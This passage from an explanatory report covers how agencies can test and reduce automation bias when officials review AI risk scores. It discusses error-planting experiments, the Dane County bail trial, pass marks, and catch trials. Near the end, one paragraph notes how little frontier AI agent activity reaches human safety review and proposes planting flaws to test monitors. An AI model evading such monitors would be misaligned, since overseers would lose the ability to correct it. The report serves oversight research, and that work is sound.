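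The result depends heavily on how obvious the tool's errors are. Officials will seem better at catching errors than they are if the wrong ratings are absurd, and worse if nothing in the file contradicts them. The tool's past mistakes are the best guide to how obvious the errors should be, and researchers can use those mistakes in the experiment if there are enough of them. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, used 10 historical patient cases on which an algorithm's performance ranged from strong to misleading. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess the patients with and without the algorithm's help.

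The participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by the researchers, reports that they did 53% to 67% better with the algorithm's predictions than without them when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The percentages measure how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100% would mean they were more concerned about non-emergencies than about emergencies. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, and its bad predictions led nurses to get those cases wrong too.

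A computer should assign officials to the two groups at random, after sorting them by office and experience so that neither group gets most of the long-serving staff. Assigning officials is usually better than assigning individual cases, because someone who sees a rating on one call and none on the next may carry habits from one to the other.

The officials should then work at their normal speed, about 12 cases a day in Molly's job, and with the usual interruptions. They should use the real tool, because a mock-up cannot reveal the mistakes typical of the product an agency is buying. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that about a third of the studies it reviewed used a simulated AI system.

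The software can ask officials for a first judgement before it shows the rating, then record their final one. Because this question may make officials rely less on the rating, the borough also needs a group that sees the rating without being asked first. Comparing these two groups and a third without the tool would show how much the question affects officials' decisions. If the question greatly reduces the number of the tool's errors that officials follow, the borough may want to keep it in the finished product.

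Before anyone sees the results, the researchers should publish what they will compare and how. Researchers do this less routinely than one might expect. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, cite a survey of 41 randomised trials of AI in healthcare that found a systematic failure to follow reporting standards.

### How many cases and officials

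A test needs enough cases in which the tool is wrong, and these are much scarcer than cases in general. Suppose that unaided officials decide 25% of such cases wrongly. The borough wants to be able to detect a rise to 40% among officials who see the wrong advice. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of finding this one if it does exist. The standard formula for the number of judgements in each group is:

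*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.25 and *p*₂ = 0.40, this gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 149

Each group therefore needs about 149 judgements on cases where the tool is wrong. If the tool errs in 5% of cases and the researchers plant no errors, each group needs 149 ÷ 0.05 = 2,980 judgements in total to get that many. If the researchers plant errors until 20% of outputs are wrong, 745 judgements are enough.

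These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but one careless official can follow ten bad ratings in a row. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between officials. If the correlation is 0.1 and each official judges 10 cases with wrong advice, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

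That raises the requirement from 149 judgements to about 283, or 29 officials per group. Each official decides 50 cases, with errors in 20% of them, which takes about four days. The test therefore takes roughly 240 working days across all 58 officials. A large agency can spare that much staff time for a tool it will use for years, but many small ones could not.

The correlation is only a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.3, the borough would need 56 officials per group. Small effects also require large samples. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 judgements per group, before any adjustment for differences between officials. A small test that finds no effect may therefore have missed a real one.

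The planted errors are a sample, just as the officials are. If all 58 officials judge the same 10 errors, researchers will learn a lot about those 10 but little about the thousands of others the tool could make. Giving different officials different errors avoids this problem and only requires preparing more cases.

### Starting with lay people

Because officials' time is expensive, Green recommends that developers begin with lay people in a laboratory setting, often an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These experiments are quick and low-stakes, and can show where people go wrong with the tool and which remedies look promising. Developers and governments would then study practitioners in a laboratory, testing the remedies that worked best on lay people. The agency would put the tool into use only if the practitioners also oversaw it well and made better decisions with it, and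 would have a plan for monitoring them afterwards.

The lay stage is useful for comparing screen designs. A layout that confuses 500 members of the public will probably confuse some caseworkers too, and the developer can find this out in an afternoon. But the lay results should not count towards approving a tool, because *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that complex tasks may not suit crowd workers, and the West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did.

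Green accepts that an agency could test only practitioners, and expects lay experiments to become less essential as researchers learn more. For a specialised tool, skipping the lay experiment seems sensible, because testing people who have never read a child protection file won't show a developer much about how Molly will read one.

### Past cases, silent runs and field trials

An agency can test the tool on closed cases, run it silently beside normal work, or give it to officials in a random share of live cases.

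| Setting | What officials see | What it can show about automation bias | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or invented cases | The tool's output, with planted errors | How often officials follow wrong advice, in artificial conditions | None |
| Silent run | Nothing from the tool | Nothing directly, but it reveals the tool's real errors | None from the tool |
| Randomised field trial | The tool's output in some live cases | How the tool changes real decisions | Some decisions may get worse |

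Invented cases avoid the privacy problems of real files, and language models have made them much cheaper to write. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a test of automation bias in which 20 trainee radiologists assessed synthetic patients, whose details experts had checked. The researchers suggest that institutions could use such tests before they try a tool on real cases. However, the trainees read written descriptions instead of scans, which removes much of the difficulty of the job. Invented child protection files would have a similar weakness if they were tidier than real ones.

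A silent run is good preparation for either of the other designs. The tool scores each new case without showing anyone the score, and the agency later compares the scores with what happened. This gives the agency an up-to-date error rate and a set of real mistakes to use in the test. Staff must not find out the scores during the run. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, which discusses a silent trial in healthcare, warns that both distrust of new technology and over-reliance on it can distort attempts to measure a tool's performance separately from its users.

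In a field trial, researchers can look for deference without planting errors in the tool's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received assessments from a chatbot before seeing patients. A classifier did no better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the chatbot. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor could accept a wrong suggestion and write it up in her own words, and the comparison did not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

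### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people who have just been arrested. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say that, to their knowledge, it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

The tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns the two scores and the flag into a recommendation for the judge at the first hearing. The judge can accept a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or demand cash bail. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes hears from the lawyers about the person's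 job, family and record.

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff printed the scores and the recommendation for the judge only if the number was even. Only that clerk knew the numbers in advance, so prosecutors could not steer people into one group. The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers planned to follow each person for two years.

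The interim analysis covered 1,891 people from the first 12 months. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Judge did not see the tool's output (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
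| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The judge moved towards the tool's recommendations for both signature bonds and cash bail, but the two shifts cancelled out, leaving 705 signature bonds in each group. Comparing only those totals would have hidden the tool's effect. The judge still did not defer to it blindly, and rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

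The selective labels problem makes it harder to tell whether the decisions improved, since nobody learns how the people who had to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way round this. Since chance decided who was in each group, roughly the same share of both groups would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of those people received one when the judge saw the tool's output, then fewer of them must have faced a needless demand for cash. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in the judge's error rate from the signature bonds alone:

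change in error rate = change in share given a signature bond who offended − change in share given a signature bond who did not

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, the share of everyone in the group who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime was 1.07 points lower with the tool (202 of 948) than without it (211 of 943). The share who received one and did not offend was 0.67 points higher with the tool (503 of 948, compared with 494 of 943). The judge's error rate was therefore 1.74 points lower with the tool. With this many cases, the margin of error on that simple calculation is about seven points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

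Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this method and found no significant change in the judge's errors on missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. No case in the trial left the decision to the tool, so they could only set limits on how well it would have done alone. They found that it would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judge did, especially from non-white people. A judge who always deferred to the tool would therefore have done worse, and the county had no reason to want more deference on grounds of accuracy. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

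In the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (January 2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues found modest shifts towards the tool's advice. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the court had the tool's output and 58% when it did not. But 28% of people committed a new crime in the cases with the tool and 27% in those without, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

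Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The tool may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. Bail may also have made little difference, since only about 5% of people seemed likely to behave better because they had to pay. If so, the tool's advice, good or bad, could not have changed outcomes much. A field trial that measured only outcomes could then miss severe automation bias, so it is worth also recording decisions and testing officials on cases with known answers.

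The trial gave the tool's output to the prosecution and defence as well as the judge, so a judge might have moved towards a recommendation because a lawyer argued for it. The lawyers would also see the output in practice, but including them makes the result a less direct measure of the judge's own deference.

Raji and Liu's more basic objection is that showing a judge the score in only some cases can change how the judge uses it. The interim study involved one judge, who saw the tool's score in about half of the cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who has a score only half the time may settle on a routine that ignores it. In one of their models, the judge follows the tool only once the share of past cases with a score exceeds some threshold. If the threshold were 60%, a trial that showed the score in half of the cases would find no effect, but the judge would follow every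 recommendation when the county introduced the tool in all cases.

Raji and Liu derived this possibility from theory and simulation, and they do not show that the Dane County judge behaved this way. The table suggests the judge did respond somewhat. Still, a better design would assign judges to see the score in different shares of their cases, from none to all. That requires many judges, and a single county may not have enough.

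Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report. The trial was careful research, but its result came too late to inform the county's decision on whether to adopt the tool. An agency that wants a test to affect deployment has to agree in advance to wait for the result, which is much easier when the test takes weeks.

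### What can distort the result

People often take more care when they know they are being watched. If officials still follow a lot of wrong advice in a test, the agency should take that seriously, since they will probably be no more careful in their daily work. A good result is less reassuring, because officials may be less careful outside the test. The test could also overstate the problem, because some officials may not try very hard when no child is at risk. It would help to tell officials that the tool can make mistakes, which they should know anyway, without saying that researchers have planted some. The agency should promise beforehand not to use anyone's score against them, and explain the planted errors afterwards.

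Planting errors can make officials more vigilant. Someone who sees the tool go wrong in one case out of five will soon stop trusting it, although at work it may be wrong only once in 20. Raji and Liu include this effect in their models, along with the possibility that people respond to fewer high-risk flags when they see too many of them. Accuracy may have only a fairly small effect on reliance. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* drew on three randomised experiments with a total of 3,502 participants and found that reliance rose only modestly as AI became more accurate. But its model leaves out time pressure and accountability, which matter a great deal in a busy office.

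An agency can avoid the problem by keeping errors at their natural rate and recruiting more people. At a 5% error rate, an official who decides 50 cases sees only two or three wrong outputs, so on the earlier assumptions the borough would need about 69 officials per group instead of 29. If it cannot find that many, it could use the 20% rate for most officials and the 5% rate for a smaller group to get a rough idea of whether the difference matters.

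Complacency is harder to test for because it develops over time, as people get used to a tool that works. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his own experiments relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave them wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola concludes that agencies should test whether officials can detect failures after repeated exposure. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was or how quickly it appeared.

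In *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, Mansoor describes a four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 67 people judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. According to the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But the lab's *Your brain on AI* reports that by the end they were 15% worse at spotting fake news without AI than they had been before, though about a quarter felt they had improved. A one-day test would have missed this decline. However, the decline was in unaided skill, which is different from the ability to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

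Researchers can imitate some of this by starting the test with a run of correct outputs, as the mammogram study did with its first 10 images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they behave later, so even a short run could matter. The order of the errors matters for the same reason. If one official sees a glaring mistake in her second case and another sees none until her thirtieth, they are in effect taking different tests. Researchers should either fix the order or randomise it separately for each official.

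An experiment before deployment cannot reproduce the habits officials form over a year of using the tool. An agency could get closer by borrowing officials from another agency that already uses it and giving them the same closed cases as its own officials, who are new to the tool. If the experienced users catch far fewer errors, that is a warning that officials may become less vigilant with use, although the two agencies may differ in other ways. Without this comparison, the agency should treat its result as a measure of how officials behave when the tool is new.

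Planting errors in live cases can endanger people, although it would solve several of these problems by testing officials as they do their real work at their real pace. An agency that planted a false low rating on a live call about a child would risk that child's safety to measure its staff, and De-Arteaga and colleagues rejected random errors in live screening for this reason. The Dane County researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output but never falsified it, which is much easier to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps. Agencies can sometimes plant errors in live work safely if someone corrects every missed one before the decision takes effect, but that method is for supervising a tool already in use.

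### Simulated officials

Replacing the officials in the experiment with language models would be much cheaper. A developer could tell a model that it is a tired social worker with 12 cases to finish, show it the files and ratings, and run thousands of tests overnight.

So far, simulated people have been poor substitutes for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people using AI agents on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of customer service, also found that simulated users may be unreliable stand-ins and can show demographic biases. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou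 (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it did not simulate their behaviour accurately, though they present their work as a case study rather than an evaluation of the whole approach.

These studies were about customers and writers, not officials reviewing risk scores, and newer models may do better. But the faults they found would be serious in a test of automation bias. A simulated caseworker that is too cooperative might accept advice that a real one would question. Simulators that are too alike will hide the differences between careful and careless officials. A model also does not get tired or worry about what its supervisor will think. The developer can tell it to act as if it did, but the result then depends on the developer's guess about how much fatigue and worry matter.

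If the tool is a language model, a simulated official that runs on the same model or a closely related one may share its blind spots. The simulated official could then accept a mistake that Molly would have noticed at once, or miss the same fact in the file that the tool missed.

Simulation is more useful for finding faults in the test itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and lets researchers read their reasoning to see whether they understood a question as intended. Real people then take the corrected study. Molly's borough could use a similar system to check for ambiguous instructions or planted errors that contradict themselves before it takes 58 social workers away from their phones.

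## Pass marks, repairs and checks once a tool is in use

Molly's borough should decide which test results would allow the tool to go into use before it sees them. If it waits, it can probably find some measure on which the tool did well. Green wants evidence that a tool improves decisions and names accuracy and fairness as common standards, but says the precise meaning of "improves" depends on the decision. Each agency therefore has to choose its own pass mark.

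### Five possible pass marks

In the 1,000-case example, the official was right in 80% of cases on her own and in 87.8% with the tool, which was right in 90%. She followed 68 of the tool's 100 wrong outputs. Whether these results are good enough depends on the rule for passing.

| Pass mark | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Better than the unaided official | Passes by 7.8 points |
| No more than 2 points worse than the unaided official | Passes |
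| Better than the tool alone | Fails by 2.2 points |
| Officials follow no more than 40% of wrong advice | Fails, at 68% |
| No wider gap between groups than before | Unknown without unaided results for each group |

The minimum pass mark is that officials do better with the tool than without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that some researchers judge people and AI this way and never measure over-reliance itself. But an official can pass without checking anything. The one in the example would have been right in 90% of cases if she had accepted every output. This pass mark therefore shows whether the tool is worth having, but not whether human oversight works.

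A "no worse" rule suits a tool whose main purpose is to save time. If a summary halves the reading and decisions stay as good, the agency may reasonably want it. No test can prove that two accuracy rates are identical, so the agency chooses a margin and requires the whole range of uncertainty to stay within it. The number of judgements in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

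If accuracy (*p*) is 80%, the test needs about 1,000 judgements per group for a margin of 5 points and about 6,300 for a margin of 2 points, before allowing for differences between officials. The agency should also work out how many people the margin could affect. In an office that makes 50,000 decisions a year, a margin of 2 points would allow up to 1,000 more wrong decisions.

An agency that required officials using a tool to beat the tool alone would tend to reject its most accurate tools. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The difference disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI. The comparison is still worth publishing,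 because an agency whose officials don't beat the tool can't claim that human review makes it more accurate.

A ceiling on the wrong advice that officials follow addresses automation bias most directly. The agency needs to pair it with a limit on needless overrides, since an official who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how to turn such a pair of limits into the sensitivity that reviewers need:

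required sensitivity = z(1 − false alarm rate) + z(share of errors caught)

To catch 90% of errors while rejecting only 5% of correct outputs, an official needs a sensitivity of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93. The official in the example had a sensitivity of 1.09. The ceiling on how often officials follow wrong advice also has to allow for chance. In a test the size of the borough's, the observed rate would have to be about 32% or lower for the borough to be confident that the true rate was below 40%.

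The pass mark should probably require that no group does worse with the tool than without it, and treat a wider gap between groups as a reason to look for a repair. Suppose that officials working alone make errors in 15% of cases about people born in the country and 20% of cases about migrants, and that with the tool the figures are 10% and 17%. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 7. A strict ban on wider gaps would reject this tool, and would accept one that only made decisions worse for people born in the country.

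For a serious decision, the agency should probably combine several of these rules, requiring that officials using the tool make fewer errors than unaided officials, that they follow wrong advice no more often than a set limit, and that no group is left worse off. Each rule addresses a failure that the others can miss.

### Why the cost of each error matters

"Fewer errors" can be misleading if some errors do much more damage than others. Suppose the 1,000 cases are about whether people should keep a benefit.

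| | Official alone | Official with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit wrongly ended | 60 | 90 |
| Benefit wrongly continued | 140 | 32 |
| All errors | 200 | 122 |
| Weighted cost, if wrongly ending a benefit counts five times as much | 440 | 482 |

The weighted error total is 140 + (5 × 60) = 440 without the tool and 32 + (5 × 90) = 482 with it. The tool raises accuracy by 7.8 points but makes the decisions more harmful, because there are 108 fewer overpayments but 30 more people lose money they were entitled to.

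The result depends on the weight, *w*. The two weighted error totals are equal when 140 + 60*w* = 32 + 90*w*, which gives *w* = 3.6. If wrongly ending a benefit is less than 3.6 times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the tool is the better choice. An agency that finds it hard to agree on an exact weight can instead decide whether it is above or below 3.6.

The calculation also shows how much a repair has to achieve. If a change to the screen or the procedure prevented nine of the 90 wrongful terminations and caused no other errors, the cost would fall to 437, slightly below the cost without the tool.

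### Green's grid

Green proposes starting one step earlier, by asking whether the tool should have any part in the decision. After ruling out unacceptable uses, he places each remaining case on a grid.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, alone or mostly. The tool has a role only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
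| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, alone or mostly. | People decide, alone or mostly. The tool has a role only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. |

Discretion here means judgement about how to apply vague or conflicting goals to one person's circumstances. Checking how long a claimant has lived in the country needs little discretion, while deciding whether to remove a child needs a great deal. A tool is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair, if it measures the outcome it claims to measure, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. It doesn't matter how many people trust it. The standard rises with the stakes, so a tool could be trustworthy enough to sort applications but not to refuse them.

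In the two mixed cells, the agency should leave the tool out by default and use pass marks to decide whether to make an exception. In the cell where a trustworthy tool handles a decision that needs little discretion, Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. An official might supervise the tool there, but the agency should not encourage her to intervene unnecessarily. In the cell where the tool is poor and the decision needs a lot of discretion, good test results for officials would not justify using the tool.

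Green accepts that many cases fall between the cells, and describes the grid as marking the ends of two scales. The grid is less helpful for deciding who assigns the labels. An agency that wants a tool has a strong incentive to call it trustworthy and to describe the decision as a simple prediction. Many decisions also involve both prediction and judgement. Checking whether a claimant's declared income matches her tax record is largely factual, but deciding whether a mismatch was dishonest requires judgement.

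### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

When a tool fails a test, the agency can often change something and test again. The most popular repair is to make officials commit to an answer before they see the tool's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) classes this as a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts quick, intuitive thinking. In an influential earlier experiment, such techniques reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones the most frustrating.

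The evidence closest to government work is less encouraging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, imitated RisCanvi, a system that Catalonia's prisons use to predict reoffending. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public judged three defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that defendant before seeing the advice, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the wrong advice and could change their answers, only 43.2% of their final decisions were right. This was not significantly better than the 34.2% of final decisions that were right in the group that saw the advice first.

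Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, and 58 with the right one. The other 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, a compromise between the evidence and the advice. An override log would have recorded them as disagreeing with the AI. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had a similar result. Only 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

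These were lay people, and a caseworker may defend her view more firmly. Confidence seems to matter. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI and found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch, even after allowing for whether that answer was right. But if confidence rather than correctness decides who holds out, making a first judgement would help officials keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

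Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI to give a second opinion on a human decision, with an outside auditor or a committee settling disagreements. This would stop a good first judgement from turning into a compromise with the AI. It would also take a lot of staff time, because the official in the example disagreed with the tool in 260 of 1,000 cases, and each of those would need another person to settle it.

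### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Recent experiments give agencies little reason to rely on explanations, which appeal to them because only the screen has to change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered study, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often people accepted correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

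Better displays can create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With the existing display, participants missed small but important errors. With a new one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

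Explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A statement that a family has had "no previous contact with services" is easy to check if one click opens the family's record, but a list of the 12 factors behind a risk score does not make the score easier to check.

Showing both sides of a question has also had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and a language model that was right about 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling officials to look things up may therefore not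 be enough.

Showing an AI's confidence seems to work somewhat better than explaining its output. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy. Showing the AI's confidence did help, while asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also found a gain, estimated at 7.6 points, but with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 13.9). It showed both a general accuracy figure and a rating for each case, so it is unclear which helped. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier results on both confidence displays and explanations as mixed.

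A confidence display is useful only if the tool's confidence ratings tend to be lower when it is wrong. If researchers testing the display attach a low rating to every planted error, officials will catch the errors easily and the display will seem to work. The planted errors should have the same spread of ratings as the tool's real mistakes, including high ones.

### Training and practice

Courses on AI are the easiest repair to announce but among the weakest. In one trial, errors planted in a chatbot's answers lowered the scores of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. This happened even though only about 70% of the doctors in the trial consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

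Practising the job without the tool preserves the skill that checking requires. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model in which an organisation chooses how much human skill to maintain. With the best automated checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice. It catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace, but they show how a sensible manager who isn't complacent could still let staff lose the skills an agency needs when its tool fails.

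Some industries already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan would adapt this to human checking by requiring a minimum amount of unaided work, a periodic unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. The agency also has to record the practice. The American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that it was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

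### Changing the job

Many reviewers fail because they have too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make. These were design workshops, so they do not show how many more errors reviewers would catch with a lighter caseload.

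An agency can find that out itself by testing officials at two speeds. At 12 cases in a seven-hour day, Molly has 35 minutes for each. If officials pass only when they have 50 minutes, the borough should make a limit of about eight cases a day a condition of approving the tool. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, proposes allowing more time for a decision than a competent reviewer needs, and checks this by comparing the median review time with the time allowed. The same rule would also suit a welfare office.

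Paperwork rules can also push officials to agree with a tool. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. Agudo and colleagues report that in Catalonia a second person must validate any change to a RisCanvi rating, and that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. One repair is to require reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for overriding it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the techniques that have reduced over-reliance, but the idea needs a trial with caseworkers, who may soon paste in the same sentence each time they agree. A requirement to cite one fact from the file that the tool did not mention would be harder to meet without reading the file.

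Splitting the task can spare people the checking they do badly. In the benefit example, the agency could let the tool recommend only that payments continue, and leave every possible termination to officials who have seen no recommendation. That would target the 90 errors that do the most harm, though it would save less time.

How an agency divides reviews between staff and an AI tool determines which errors go unnoticed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. It compares having staff review only the cases an AI flags with having them also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Even if the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, compared with 27 for the combined approach. In the combined approach,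 a flagged error that staff fail to correct does more harm than an error the AI misses, because flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards. An agency that copied this design should therefore recheck a sample of the flagged cases.

After any repair, the agency needs to test the tool again on new cases, with a limit on the number of attempts. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a tool that ought to fail, the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the tool still fails at the agreed limit, the agency should withdraw it. Withdrawal is the only repair certain to remove the influence of the tool's errors, though it also gives up whatever the tool did well.

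### Catch trials

A pass shows how officials behaved during the test. To find out whether they still catch errors a year later, an agency can run catch trials, in which it inserts known errors into ordinary work.

Airports have done this for years with software called threat image projection, which sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a bag's X-ray image. The screener does not know which threats are artificial. If she stops the bag, she sees a message that the threat was not real and then checks the original image. She also sees a message if she misses one. Managers can track the share of artificial threats each screener catches and which kinds people tend to miss.

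The method gives screeners feedback that their job otherwise lacks. It also makes threats seem less rare, which helps because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. For the same reason, screeners may catch a larger share of the artificial threats than they would of real ones if the artificial ones stopped. The results apply only to the kinds of threats in the software's library.

A benefits agency could copy most of the airport method. It would take a case that a senior official had already decided, replace the tool's correct recommendation with a wrong one, and put the case in an ordinary queue. Gan and Gan also recommend planting errors in cases that somebody has already verified. An airport screener learns the truth within seconds, but a wrong benefit decision could trigger a letter and stop a payment before the planted error is revealed. The software would therefore have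 to hold every decision on a test case until it had revealed the error and restored the correct result.

Suppose 60 officials each receive two planted errors a month among about 240 cases, which gives the office 120 results a month. If officials catch 70% of the errors, the monthly margin of error is about 8 points either way, small enough for the office to notice a serious decline. Each official's yearly score is based on only 24 planted errors and has a margin of about 18 points, so the agency shouldn't use these scores to rank or punish individuals.

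Test errors take work to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a project that inserted 100 errors into research papers, 10 in each, to test AI reviewers. The first errors were too basic, and the AI models caught them straight away. Good errors often required deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. An agency that tests only for false statements could easily miss that officials fail to notice what a summary leaves out.

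Catch trials should also cover cases that never reach a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity at such companies reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws across all agent activity, counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people, and measuring the time from an action to its correction. For a fraud tool, this would mean planting some fraudulent claims that the tool does not flag, because a trial limited to flagged claims would not measure omission errors.

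Catch trials, which plant errors in the tool's advice, keep officials alert by making a good tool look worse than it is. If the planted errors are too frequent, officials may start rejecting correct advice, so the agency should also track how often they override the tool when it is right. It should tell staff that catch trials take place, as airports do, without saying which cases they are.

### Audits and override logs

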